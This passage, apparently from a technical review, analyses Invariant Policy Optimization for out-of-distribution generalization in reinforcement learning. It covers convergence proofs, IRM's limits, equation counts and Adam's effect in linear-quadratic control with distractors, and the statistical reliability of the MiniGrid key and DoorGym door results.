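On the last turn, player 2 would need a weight of 1.5 to restore the total to 0.8, but the limit prevents this, so the total stays at 0.3, the smaller of the two best weights. If the best weights have opposite signs, the players end up at opposite limits and the total is 0. If the best weights are equal, the feature keeps its full weight.

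The proof of convergence requires that each domain's best weights lie within the limits and that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. It also requires every feature whose best weight varies between domains to be uncorrelated with all the others. Each player then needs at most $2w^{\text{sup}}/\Delta_{\min}$ turns, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero difference between the domains' best weights on any feature. For some models in which a hidden common cause creates the spurious correlation, the resulting predictor is closer to the ideal one than the predictor from pooled training is. With an odd number of domains, the players' weights on each varying feature add up to the median of the domains' best weights.

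The limits mattered a lot in an experiment with one cause and one effect of the target, where the ideal weights were $(1,0)$. The game gave $(0.95,0.05)$ with a limit of 2 and $(0.34,0.67)$ without limits. Pooled training also gave $(0.34,0.67)$, and IRM gave $(0.63,0.44)$. The proof doesn't cover this case because the effect correlates with the cause.

In the table above, play stops at the limit, and the final weight is optimal in only one of the domains. Even without being invariant, the predictor can generalize better than one trained on the pooled data. IPO has no such limits, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. Even if we ignored the difference between regression and control, linear control with distractors would violate the proof's conditions, because the distractor is an exact linear function of the state.

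### When the constraint excludes nothing

Suppose that some policy $\pi^*$ is optimal in every training domain, with $\Phi$ set to the identity. Then

$$\sum_{d=1}^{n_d} R^d(\pi^*)=\sum_{d=1}^{n_d}\max_{\pi}R^d(\pi).$$

No policy can have a larger sum, so $\pi^*$ also maximizes the pooled return. Conversely, any policy that maximizes the pooled return must be optimal in every domain, because a shortfall in one domain cannot be made up in another. The invariant policies are therefore the same as the ideal solutions of pooled training, even if pooled training weights the domains unequally, provided every weight is positive.

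Training $\Phi$ doesn't change this, because the identity together with $\pi^*$ already meets IPO's constraints and has the highest possible sum. A policy like $\pi^*$ exists whenever the optimal actions are the same across domains, as IPO requires, and the observation contains enough information to choose them. IPO can still end up with a different policy from pooled training, but only because the two procedures reach different members of the same set of optimal policies or stop before reaching it. The equilibrium theorem cannot explain such a difference.

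The set can also be very large. In the key task, for example, a sufficiently flexible network can add the term $k\,c(c-1)$ to the score for one of the actions, where $c$ is the color code of the key. The term is zero for red and green keys for any $k$, but for a grey key it is $20k$, which can be large enough to decide the action. Every value of $k$ satisfies the constraint.

This is possible because the observation reveals the domain, so a policy can treat each domain separately and be optimal in all of them, even if the best actions differ. For example, it could use one routine for red keys and another for green. Color doesn't reveal the domain in Colored MNIST, but a visible factor always does when a designer groups levels by it, as IPO's designers usually do. The distractor task restricts policies to linear ones, which can't treat the domains separately, although a flexible network could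 identify the distractor matrix from the full observation.

The number of levels also matters because, in practice, training measures returns on a limited set, such as the 48 levels in the key task. A network with enough capacity could recognize each layout and learn the best route for it. Its average return would then be as high as possible in both domains, whatever features it used to tell the layouts apart. Splitting the levels into domains would not favor a more general policy, because a policy that is optimal on every level is optimal for any grouping of them.

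The three-feature version of the one-step task has the same problem, even though its policy has no flexibility. The players approach the weights $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, but all weights of the form $(t,\,1-t,\,0)$ are optimal in both domains. In a new domain where the second feature is $-s$, these weights produce the action $(2t-1)s$ and a reward of $-4(1-t)^2s^2$. If $t$ is below 0.5, the action has the wrong sign. A third training domain in which the second feature changes would leave $t=1$ as the only solution. For linear control, a similar count of equations gives the number of domains needed.

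### Limits proved for invariant risk minimization

IRM has its own guarantee for linear models, but it needs many domains. As Ahuja and colleagues summarize it in *Linear Regression Games*, IRM recovers the ideal predictor if the number of domains grows in proportion to the number of features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification model in which some features have a stable link to the label and others have a link that changes between domains. With linear representations, and apart from degenerate cases, IRM removes the unstable features if there are more training domains than unstable dimensions. If there are no more domains than unstable dimensions, a representation that still uses unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the truly invariant predictor. Better optimization would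 not help, because this result concerns the ideal constraint. As in the three-feature example, the failure occurs because a few domains do not constrain the predictor enough.

One result for nonlinear representations concerns the gradient penalty that IRMv1 uses in place of the constraint. It shows that a predictor can have almost no penalty and match the invariant predictor on nearly all training data, yet behave like a predictor trained on pooled data when the test domains differ enough from the training domains.

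In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that IRMv1 can fail in an even simpler setting, a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for color. For some pairs of training domains, IRMv1 produced a predictor that did worse in new domains than one trained on the pooled data. They attributed this to the difference between the full IRM constraint and IRMv1, its practical version.

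A small example shows how that gap arises. Suppose a model predicts 1 and 2 for two equally common kinds of input, and the correct values are 3 and 1. Multiplying both predictions by a common factor cannot reduce the squared error, because the gradient with respect to that factor is proportional to $(3-1)\cdot 1+(1-2)\cdot 2=0$. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero, and IRMv1 accepts the model. But a predictor that could apply any function to the model's output would map 1 to 3 and 2 to 1 and make no error, so the full constraint with flexible predictors rejects the model.

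IPO doesn't use IRMv1's penalty, so the results about IRMv1 don't apply to it directly. The results about the ideal constraint are more relevant, because equilibria of the game satisfy that constraint exactly. These results were proved for prediction rather than control, but there is no reason to expect that longer episodes would reduce the number of domains needed.

### Hidden variables and one-step decisions

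Invariance can matter when the best policy on the full observation varies between domains. The numerical example from "Invariant Risk Minimization" becomes a decision problem if the action is a guess at $Y$ and the reward is minus the squared error. The agent cannot observe the noise in $Y$, but it can estimate that noise using $X_2$, an effect of $Y$. The best policy using both $X_1$ and $X_2$ has an average squared error of about 0.9 in the first training domain and 0.95 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant policy, which uses only $X_1$. If something shifts $X_2$ by 10 in a new domain, the invariant policy is unaffected, but the other policy's squared error rises by over 80 because it puts a weight of more than 0.9 on $X_2$.

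Fixed-Phi cannot find this safe policy by reaching an equilibrium, because no equilibrium exists while $X_2$ remains in the input. Ahuja and colleagues argue in an appendix that the game with $\Phi$ set to the identity recovers the direct causes of the target, assuming that the noise in the target is independent of those causes. But their derivation also drops a term that vanishes only if the noise is unrelated to all the other features, and $X_2$ contains that noise. Variable-Phi could in principle remove $X_2$, but Algorithm 1 updates $\Phi$ only to increase the summed return, and $X_2$ increases the return in both domains. No step penalizes a representation for which the game has no equilibrium.

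Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, studied this situation for one-step decisions, known as contextual bandits. The agent observes some variables $X$, chooses one of finitely many actions and receives a reward that may also depend on hidden variables $U$. The distributions of $X$ and $U$ may differ between domains, but the way the reward depends on $X$, $U$ and the action stays the same. The aim is to maximize the worst-case reward over all domains, including new ones. They argue that invariance of the policy matters only if there are hidden variables. In that case, under further assumptions, an optimal invariant policy is guaranteed to generalize. They cite IPO among earlier work in which they consider the actual benefits of causality and invariance unclear.

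Suppose the domains are hospitals, $U$ is an unmeasured trait of the patient that affects how well a drug works, and $X_1$ is a laboratory value that depends on both the trait and the hospital's equipment. $X_1$ contains information about the trait, but its relation to the trait differs between hospitals, so a policy that uses $X_1$ may fail in a new hospital. An invariant policy can still use a variable $X_3$ that depends on the trait, provided that the hospital doesn't affect $X_3$. By the reasoning of Saengkyongam and colleagues, the key task and linear control don't need invariance, because the agent can choose the best action in both without using color or the distractor.

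Their method also tests for invariance, which IPO never does. The test uses data that an earlier policy collected. If that policy used $X_1$ to choose treatments, the hospital affects the reward through $X_1$ and the treatment. The link between the reward and a safe variable can then appear to vary between hospitals, so the test has to account for the difference between the earlier policy and the one under consideration.

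The guarantee depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet in IPO's setting. One is that whatever is invariant across the training domains stays invariant in new ones, which is false for the second feature in the three-feature example. The other, which a grey key violates, is that the observed variables can take the same range of values in every domain, so the policy never has to extrapolate in a new one.

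## Experiments on linear-quadratic control with distractors

Linear control is the easiest of the IPO paper's three tasks to analyze, because a policy is a matrix, a formula gives its cost, and the equilibrium theorem applies without caveats about network size. The invariant policies are also optimal for pooled training here, yet Sonar and colleagues found that IPO did much better than pooled training in new domains, so the difference must come from how the two procedures train.

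### The task

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the task as a simplified model of a problem seen in agents trained on video games. In Sonic The Hedgehog, trained agents relied on the timer and scoreboard, which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still learn the training levels. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.

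The linear version replaces the game with a *linear-quadratic regulator*, a standard problem in control theory. The state $s_t$ is a list of 20 numbers, and so is the action $a_t$. The next state and the total cost are

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t,\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(s_t^\top Qs_t+a_t^\top Ra_t\big).$$

In the experiments of Sonar and colleagues, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ are identity matrices, so the action is added directly to $As_t$ and the cost is the sum of the squares of all states and actions. The best controller pushes the state toward zero, but not so hard that its actions add more to the cost than they remove. $A$ is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the state without changing its length, so the state doesn't shrink without control.

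The agent observes two transformed copies of the state, stacked on top of each other:

$$o_t=\begin{bmatrix}W_c\\W_d\end{bmatrix}s_t.$$

The matrix $W_c$ is the same in every domain and produces the stable copy of the state, which has 20 numbers. $W_d$ differs between domains and produces the distractor, a second copy that has 1,000 numbers in the standard setting. Both matrices preserve the length of the state, and either copy alone is enough to reconstruct the state. The policy is $a_t=Ko_t$, where $K$ has 20 rows and 1,020 columns. A policy that uses only the stable copy works equally well in all domains, but one that uses the distractor depends on a relation that changes between domains.

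Linear control also removes much of the randomness of reinforcement learning, because a policy's cost is deterministic and its gradient can be computed exactly. Sonar and colleagues therefore replaced PPO with gradient steps on the cost, which makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the game between the domains.

### Costs in new domains

The experiment trains a policy on 2 to 10 domains and measures its cost in a domain with a new distractor matrix. The first baseline, pooled training, adjusts one matrix $K$ to lower the combined cost of all training domains. The second, *overparameterization*, does the same with a product of two matrices, $K=K_1K_2$, whose inner dimension is 200. The product can represent the same policies as a single matrix, but gradient descent reaches different ones.

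*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* found that extra or wider linear layers reduce the generalization gap and make the overall matrix smaller. This is a case of *implicit regularization*, a preference for simpler solutions that comes from the training process rather than the objective. This effect makes overparameterization a strong baseline, since it needs no domain labels.

Sonar and colleagues report the following costs for 1,000 distractor dimensions, as means and standard deviations over 10 random seeds. The oracle, the optimal controller with access to the full state, has a cost of 32.1 in every setting.

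| Training domains | Pooled training | Overparameterization | IPO, Fixed-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 78.8 ± 3.5 |
| 3 | 90.0 ± 9.2 | 75.3 ± 4.4 | 64.8 ± 2.3 |
| 4 | 82.6 ± 4.3 | 69.4 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 1.0 |
| 5 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 52.3 ± 1.8 |
| 10 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |

Fixed-Phi has the lowest cost of the three trained policies for every number of domains. With two domains it does as well as pooled training with five, and with three it does better than pooled training with ten. With two domains, its excess cost over the oracle is 29% lower than that of pooled training, and with ten it is 70% lower. These differences are several times larger than the spread between seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

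Variable-Phi reached 71.3 with two domains. Its policy is a product of two matrices with 200 values in total, the same shape as the overparameterized baseline, so some of its advantage over Fixed-Phi may come from the extra layer. Its matching baseline is the overparameterized one, which reached 86.2, rather than pooled training with one matrix, which reached 97.7.

A second comparison keeps two training domains and changes the size of the distractor:

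| Distractor dimensions | Pooled training | Overparameterization | IPO, Fixed-Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.9 ± 3.9 | 50.9 ± 1.4 | 56.5 ± 2.2 |
| 500 | 88.0 ± 10.6 | 72.5 ± 2.4 | 68.8 ± 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 78.8 ± 3.5 |
| 1,500 | 106.8 ± 7.3 | 97.4 ± 3.9 | 87.2 ± 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 115.0 ± 2.7 | 105.1 ± 3.8 | 93.0 ± 3.2 |

Overparameterization beats Fixed-Phi at 100 dimensions (50.9 versus 56.5). From 500 dimensions on, Fixed-Phi leads, and its margin grows from 3.7 to 12.1.

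A policy that never acts has a cost of about 1,005 if the orthogonal matrix is multiplied by 0.99, as in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. The optimal cost is 32.1 with that factor and would be 32.4 without it. All the trained policies therefore control the system reasonably well in new domains, though less well than the oracle.

### How many domains would force the distractor out

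Counting equations shows that two domains, or even ten, do little to restrict the policy. The IPO paper doesn't include this count, but it follows directly from the definition of the task.

Let $F^*$ be the matrix that turns the state into the optimal action, and split $K$ into a part $K_c$ for the stable copy and a part $K_d$ for the distractor. The optimal controller is unique, so a policy is optimal in domain $i$ exactly when

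$$K_cW_c+K_dW_i=F^*,$$

where $W_i$ is the distractor matrix of that domain. For each row of $K$ this is a set of 20 equations. Two domains give 40 equations for the 1,020 weights in the row, which leaves 980 degrees of freedom.

Subtracting the first domain's equation from the others removes the stable copy and gives

$$K_d(W_i-W_1)=0\qquad\text{for } i=2,\dots,n_d.$$

With random matrices, each domain after the first adds 20 independent equations for the 1,000 distractor weights in a row. Forcing all the weights to zero takes at least 1,000 equations, so training needs 51 domains. It needs 6 domains for 100 distractor dimensions and 101 for 2,000. The published experiments all use far fewer, with at most 10 domains for 1,000 dimensions and at most 2 for every other size.

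A policy can even ignore the stable copy completely. Setting $K_c=0$ leaves $20n_d$ equations for 1,000 weights, which generally have a solution for up to 50 domains. Such a policy would be optimal in all of them and thus invariant, although it would rely only on the distractor.

The difference in cost between Fixed-Phi (78.8) and pooled training (97.7) therefore comes from which of the many optimal policies each procedure reaches, not from the invariance constraint.

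### The game with plain gradient steps

Suppose first that both methods use ordinary gradient descent. Let $J^d(K)$ be the cost of policy $K$ in domain $d$, and let $\bar K$ be the average of the players' matrices $K^1,\dots,K^{n_d}$. With learning rate $\eta$, player $d$ makes the update

$$K^d\leftarrow K^d-\frac{\eta}{n_d}\nabla J^d(\bar K).$$

The factor $1/n_d$ appears because the player's matrix makes up only that fraction of the average. If all players move at the same time, the average changes as follows:

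$$\bar K\leftarrow \bar K-\frac{\eta}{n_d^2}\sum_{d=1}^{n_d}\nabla J^d(\bar K).$$

Pooled training moves $K$ by $-\eta\sum_d\nabla J^d(K)$. The averaged policy moves in the same direction, but with two domains it moves a quarter as far per step. If both methods start at the same matrix and take small enough steps, they follow the same path and end at the same policy. The players' separate matrices may come to differ from each other, but this doesn't affect what the agent does.

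The reported gap must then come from something this derivation leaves out. The five candidates are that the players take turns instead of moving together, all methods use the Adam optimizer, the learning rates differ, IPO averages several sets of starting weights, and training may stop before it converges.

Turn-taking is unlikely to matter much, because the first player has moved the average by only one small step when the second computes its gradient. The effect on the path disappears as the steps get smaller. The learning rates were again 0.0005 for IPO and 0.001 for the baselines, but under plain gradient descent a lower rate mainly slows training. Adam has a much larger effect than either turn-taking or the difference in learning rates.

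### What Adam changes

Sonar and colleagues describe the updates as gradient descent, but their appendix specifies the Adam optimizer for all methods on this task. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so every weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small.

This makes a policy rely more on the distractor. Under plain gradient descent from very small starting weights, both training domains push the weights on the stable copy in the same direction, but each pushes the distractor weights in a different direction. With two domains, the final policy would get two thirds of its control from the stable copy and one third from the distractor. Its cost in a new domain would be about 35, close to the oracle's, and would hardly depend on the size of the distractor. The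 policy from pooled training actually had a cost of 97.7, which rose steeply with the size of the distractor.

Both facts result from using Adam. A typical entry of a matrix that produces $m$ distractor components is about $1/\sqrt m$, so each distractor weight has a small gradient. Plain gradient descent therefore changes each of these weights only slightly, whereas Adam moves all $m$ of them as far as it moves the 20 weights on the stable copy, and their combined effect on the action grows with $\sqrt m$.

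IPO reduces this effect because it averages after Adam has rescaled the steps. If the gradient for a distractor weight is 1 in the first domain and −0.8 in the second, pooled training adds them to get 0.2, and Adam turns this into a full-size step. In IPO, each player has its own version of the weight. The two players take full steps in opposite directions, so the average stays the same. For a weight on the stable copy, the gradients have the same sign, and both methods take a full step.

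With two domains, the players move about half of the distractor weights in opposite directions, so averaging leaves those weights almost unchanged, while pooled training changes all the distractor weights.

A rough estimate turns this into numbers. It assumes that starting weights are negligible and that Adam's steps have equal size throughout training. The share $\alpha$ of the control that comes from the stable copy is then

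$$\alpha_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sqrt{20}}{\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{m/n_d}},\qquad \alpha_{\text{Fixed-Phi}}=\frac{\sqrt{20}}{\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{m}/n_d}.$$

The denominators differ because pooled training and IPO combine gradient steps differently. In pooled training, each distractor weight follows the sum of $n_d$ unrelated gradients, so it fits any one domain only partly, and the distractor's effect there is divided by $\sqrt{n_d}$. In IPO, each player's steps fit its own domain fully, but averaging across players divides their contribution by $n_d$. With two domains and 1,000 dimensions, the stable copy provides 17% of the control under pooled training and 22% under Fixed-Phi.

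In a new domain the distractor matrix is unrelated to the old ones, so its contributions to the action mostly cancel and only the stable share remains. If the action is $g$ times as long as the state, the state shrinks by a factor of $0.99-g$ at every step, and the total cost is

$$20\cdot\frac{1+g^2}{1-(0.99-g)^2},\qquad g\approx0.61\,\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the formula gives the oracle's 32.1. Without fitting any quantity to the results, it gives these estimates for the other cells:

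| Training domains | Distractor dimensions | Pooled, estimated | Pooled, reported | Fixed-Phi, estimated | Fixed-Phi, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 96 | 97.7 | 76 | 78.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 83 | 90.0 | 60 | 64.8 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 76 | 82.6 | 51 | 57.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 71 | 78.6 | 47 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 58 | 68.8 | 38 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 49 | 65.9 | 43 | 56.5 |
| 2 | 500 | 76 | 88.0 | 62 | 68.8 |
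| 2 | 1,500 | 111 | 106.8 | 87 | 87.2 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 123 | 115.0 | 96 | 93.0 |

For 1,000 dimensions, the estimated difference between the methods is 20 to 25, and the reported difference is 19 to 26. The estimates are mostly too low, probably because they leave out the random disturbance that the old distractor weights cause in a new domain. This disturbance is largest when the distractor is small, which is also when the estimates are least accurate.

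The agreement makes Adam the most likely source of IPO's advantage on this task but doesn't prove it. Adam's steps are not exactly equal in size, especially late in training, and the paper contains no run without Adam. Such a run would take little compute. If the estimate is right, pooled training and Fixed-Phi without Adam would both reach a control cost of about 35 with two domains, which is lower than the 43.2 that Fixed-Phi reached with ten, and changing the optimizer would help more than IPO does.

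If Adam causes the improvement, it is still real and still depends on the domain labels. Rescaling each domain's gradient separately before combining them suppresses changes on which the domains disagree. But this rescaling doesn't require the players to reach an equilibrium, and one could do it with a single policy and no game.

### Starting weights and stopping

Averaging could also help by making the random starting weights smaller, though this is only a hypothesis. Some combinations of distractor weights have no effect in any training domain, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. They then disturb the action in any new domain where they do have an effect. The average of two independent random matrices has half the variance of one, so IPO would start with a smaller disturbance.

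*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* initialized its policies as orthogonal matrices scaled by 0.5. If IPO's experiments used the same scale, the leftover weights would add only about 1 to the cost of pooled training under plain gradient descent. Combined with the Adam estimate, they would add about 6 to the cost of pooled training and 2 to that of Fixed-Phi. This could explain some of the gap of 19, but not most of it. The starting weights could not be much larger, since pooled training would then probably begin with a system whose state grows without limit.

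For this task, the IPO paper gives the learning rates but neither the starting weights nor a stopping rule. By the same rough estimate, each weight has to move only about 0.03 in pooled training, which takes Adam about 30 steps. IPO's players need about 75 steps at their lower learning rate. Early stopping would therefore have much influence only if training ended within the first hundred steps or so.

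### An independent comparison

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) compared IPO with their own method in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using Sonar and colleagues' released code. They trained on two domains and repeated each experiment with 100 seeds. They made the task harder in one respect by multiplying the stable copy by 0.1, which makes the distractor ten times as large relative to that copy as before. They also scaled the matrix $A$ by 0.8, which makes the state shrink even without control, and initialized the policies as orthogonal matrices scaled by 0.001.

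All methods were optimal in the training domains, according to Agarwal and colleagues. In new domains, their costs exceeded the oracle's by these amounts, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| Distractor dimensions | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overparameterization | 25.8 (1.5) | 24.9 (1.1) | 24.9 (0.4) |
| IPO | 32.6 (5.0) | 27.3 (2.8) | 24.8 (0.4) |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 28.2 (0.0) | 28.2 (0.0) | 28.2 (0.0) |
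| Policy similarity | 0.03 (0.0) | 0.03 (0.0) | 0.02 (0.0) |

IPO performs far from the oracle at every size. It does worse than overparameterization at 500 and 1,000 dimensions, although it did better at those sizes in the original experiments. The two methods perform equally well at 10,000 dimensions.

These excess costs cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, because the new value of $A$ changes the scale. The optimal cost is now 27.4, and a policy that never acts costs 55.6, an excess of 28.2. (The cost formula as written by Agarwal and colleagues has an extra factor of one half, which would halve these figures, but the results in the table fit the formula without it.) IPO's excess of 24.8 to 32.6 is therefore about the same as that of a policy that never acts.

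We would expect this if the policies relied almost entirely on the distractor. Scaling the stable copy by 0.1 makes its gradients ten times smaller and also cuts the effect of any given change in its weights to a tenth. Plain gradient descent from small weights would then get only about 2% of the control from the stable copy, compared with 67% in the original version. In a new domain the distractor's contributions nearly cancel, so the agent hardly acts. The cancellation is more complete when the distractor has more components, which may be why IPO's excess cost falls from 32.6 to 24.8.

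The penalty on absolute weights was meant to encourage sparse policies, since a policy that ignores the distractor has mostly zero weights. Policies trained with this penalty have exactly the same excess cost as doing nothing, with no variation between seeds. Perhaps the penalty pushed all the weights to zero, but Agarwal and colleagues say all methods were optimal in training, and a policy with only zero weights would not be.

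The comparison doesn't show which changed setting removed IPO's advantage over overparameterization. The starting weights are so small that averaging has almost nothing to reduce, which fits the starting-weight hypothesis. But the scaling of the stable copy would by itself bring all gradient-based methods close to the cost of doing nothing. The comparison also omits pooled training with a single matrix, so it cannot show whether IPO still beats its simplest baseline.

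Agarwal and colleagues take IPO's result as evidence of a limitation of IRM. They argue that a model with zero training error satisfies IRM's criterion however badly it generalizes, and that models with many more weights than they need often reach zero error. The equation count supports this argument for linear control. With two domains and 10,000 distractor dimensions, only 40 equations restrict the 10,020 weights in each row.

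### Matching observations by behavior

The method of Agarwal and colleagues, which they also tested on tasks with pixel observations, comes within 0.03 of the oracle. It compares observations from different domains by the behavior they call for. In a deterministic task like this one, the *policy similarity metric* between observations $x$ and $y$ is

$$d^*(x,y)=\mathrm{dist}\big(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y)\big)+\gamma\,d^*(x',y').$$

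The first term is the distance between the optimal actions. The second is the distance between the observations $x'$ and $y'$ that follow those actions, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$. Two observations have distance zero if their optimal actions agree now and at every later step. In linear control this happens exactly when both observations come from the same underlying state.

The policy is again a product of two matrices, the first of which serves as the representation. During training, an additional squared loss pushes the representations of observations with almost zero distance toward each other. IPO is given only the domain each observation comes from, while this method also uses policy similarity to identify which observations in the two domains correspond. Computing policy similarity requires the optimal policies of the training domains, or good approximations to them.

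If the representations match perfectly, the part $K_d$ of the representation that reads the distractor satisfies

$$K_d(W_1-W_2)=0.$$

The condition gives only 20 equations for the 1,000 weights in each row, so it does not remove the distractor by itself. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent removes it, because gradient descent tends toward simple matrices when it starts near zero. They report that $K_d$ was zero in practice.

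The condition has the same form as the one in the equation count, and every policy that is optimal in both domains already satisfies it. Matching observations therefore rules out none of these policies. It changes the representation through which gradient descent reaches them, and this was enough to bring the cost almost down to the oracle's with the same two domains and no stronger constraint on the final policy.

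## Experiments on colored keys and on opening doors

In the other two tasks of the IPO paper, the policies are neural networks trained with PPO, so the results depend more on chance than in linear control. IPO scored higher than PPO on new domains in both tasks. But the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the use of domain labels was not the only difference between IPO and PPO.

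### The colored-key experiment

Sonar and colleagues ran the key task on a 5 × 5 grid. The robot can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object and open a door. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, calls the task difficult for classical reinforcement learning because the reward comes only at the goal. If the robot gets there after $t$ steps, it receives

$$1-0.9\,\frac{t}{250},$$

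and if it hasn't arrived after 250 steps, it receives nothing.

A grid this small has few possible layouts. If the outer ring is wall, as is usual in MiniGrid, only three squares remain on each side of the dividing wall, which leaves six ways to place the robot and the key. Many test levels probably differ from some training level only in color, so the experiment isolates the effect of color fairly well but is a weak test of whether a policy can handle new layouts.

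In the test, the door changes color along with the key, and both are grey. According to *API Reference*, the documentation of a program derived from MiniGrid, a locked door opens only with a key of its own color, so Sonar and colleagues gave the door and key the same color on every level.

Both methods used MiniGrid's default network, which has no memory. With 48 training levels, the budget of 120,000 steps allows about 20 rollouts of 128 steps on each level. Sonar and colleagues repeated the training with 10 random seeds and measured the average reward on 50 test levels for each color:

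| Key color | PPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Red (used in training) | 0.94 ± 0.004 | 0.94 ± 0.003 |
| Green (used in training) | 0.94 ± 0.005 | 0.94 ± 0.003 |
| Grey (new) | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations across seeds. With red and green keys, both methods solve the task almost perfectly. A reward of 0.94 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 17 steps.

The average rewards for grey keys are harder to interpret, because the robot could earn less by taking longer to reach the goal or by failing to reach it more often. If it always reaches the goal, PPO's average of 0.80 corresponds to about 56 steps and IPO's 0.85 to about 42. If it either solves a level as quickly as before or fails completely, PPO fails on about 15% of the levels and IPO on about 10%, a difference of fewer than three of the 50 test levels. The share of levels solved would distinguish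 these two cases.

### How certain the difference is

The standard error of the difference between the two averages follows from the reported deviations:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2}{10}+\frac{0.03^2}{10}}\approx 0.039,\qquad t\approx\frac{0.85-0.80}{0.039}\approx 1.3.$$

If the methods were equally good on average, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.14, so the data are compatible with a considerable advantage or a small disadvantage for IPO. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from PPO. With these standard deviations, detecting a true difference of 0.05 with 80% probability would require about 50 seeds per method.

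Sonar and colleagues also point out that IPO is more consistent across seeds, and the evidence for this is better. PPO's variance on grey keys is 16 times that of IPO. If rewards were normally distributed across seeds, such a ratio would occur by chance less than once in 500 experiments.

The rewards may not be normally distributed, because they cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below it. Suppose nine of the ten PPO seeds reached 0.84 and the tenth only 0.46. Their average would be 0.80 and their standard deviation 0.12, as reported, but a typical PPO policy would be about as good as a typical IPO policy. The rewards of the individual seeds would show whether one bad run accounts for most of the difference in average reward between PPO and IPO.

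PPO policies trained from different seeds perform almost identically on red and green keys, with a deviation of 0.005 or less, but differ widely on grey keys. This fits the theoretical point that many policies are optimal in both training domains. The random seed partly determines which of them a run reaches.

IPO seems to produce fewer policies that fail badly with grey keys. That would be useful even if the average reward were the same, since someone who trains a single robot gets a single seed. But averaging two networks could by itself reduce the variation between seeds. Suppose that, at a grey key, the score for picking it up should exceed the score for moving forward by 2, and that each network adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to this margin. One network then prefers the wrong action in 16% of cases. If the errors of two networks are independent, their average has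 a standard deviation of 1.4, and the averaged network scores favor the wrong action in only 8% of cases. This improvement doesn't require domain labels. IPO's players respond to each other during training, so their errors are probably not independent, and the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

### What the number 5 means to the network

The color codes may be another reason to doubt that the experiment measures invariance. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants*, blue (2), purple (3) and yellow (4) lie between the two training colors and grey (5). The number 5 still appears in every training level, because MiniGrid's walls are grey by default, but it never appears on a key or door.

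A network could thus learn to treat 5 as a sign of a wall, even though the object-type number already identifies walls. This would do no harm in training, but in the test the network could respond to a grey key or door partly as if it were an obstacle, particularly if the network applies the same weights at every square, as convolutional networks do.

The link between the number 5 and walls is equally strong in the red and green domains, so a policy that relies on it can be invariant, and neither player in IPO's game has an incentive to correct the other. If PPO does worse with grey keys because it relies on this link, IPO's constraint does nothing to prevent that.

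One could test this explanation by giving the walls another color in both training and test. Testing with blue, purple and yellow keys would also help. If the network has trouble with large color numbers in general, the reward should fall steadily from blue to grey, whereas if it confuses keys with walls, the reward should fall most for grey keys.

### Opening doors with more friction

The door experiment uses DoorGym, a simulator that Urakami, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019) introduced for training robots on many different doors. Sonar and colleagues trained a robot arm with a hook to open doors with a hinge friction of 0 or 0.1, then tested it at five friction values from 1.1 to 1.5. They used five seeds per method, and each run took 25 million steps, or about 49,000 episodes of 512 steps.

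The hinge friction values used in testing are far outside the training range. DoorGym's default range is 0 to 1. The training values cover only the lowest tenth of that range, and all the test values are above 1. The smallest test value is 11 times the largest training value.

Urakami and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the robot opens the door by at least 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. By success rate, IPO was ahead by 2.4 percentage points at friction 1.1 and by 2.8 points at 1.5. These similar gaps differ greatly in reliability:

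| Hinge friction | IPO's lead in success rate | Approximate standard error | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 points | 9 points | 0.3 |

With five seeds per method, a t-value of 2.2 corresponds to a difference that chance would produce 6% to 9% of the time, which is weak evidence for a small advantage. At friction 1.5, the results give almost no evidence about which method is better, because success rates vary so much between seeds that either method could have a true lead of 15 points. The results at the five test values also aren't independent, since Sonar and colleagues tested the same trained policies at each value.

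More strikingly, IPO learned with all five seeds to open the door by putting the robot's hook around the handle and pulling with the inside of the hook. PPO did so with only one seed and showed mixed behavior with another. It tended to use the outside of the hook instead, which gives a less secure grip. Chance would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time if the mixed seed isn't counted as proper use of the hook, and 17% of the time if it is.

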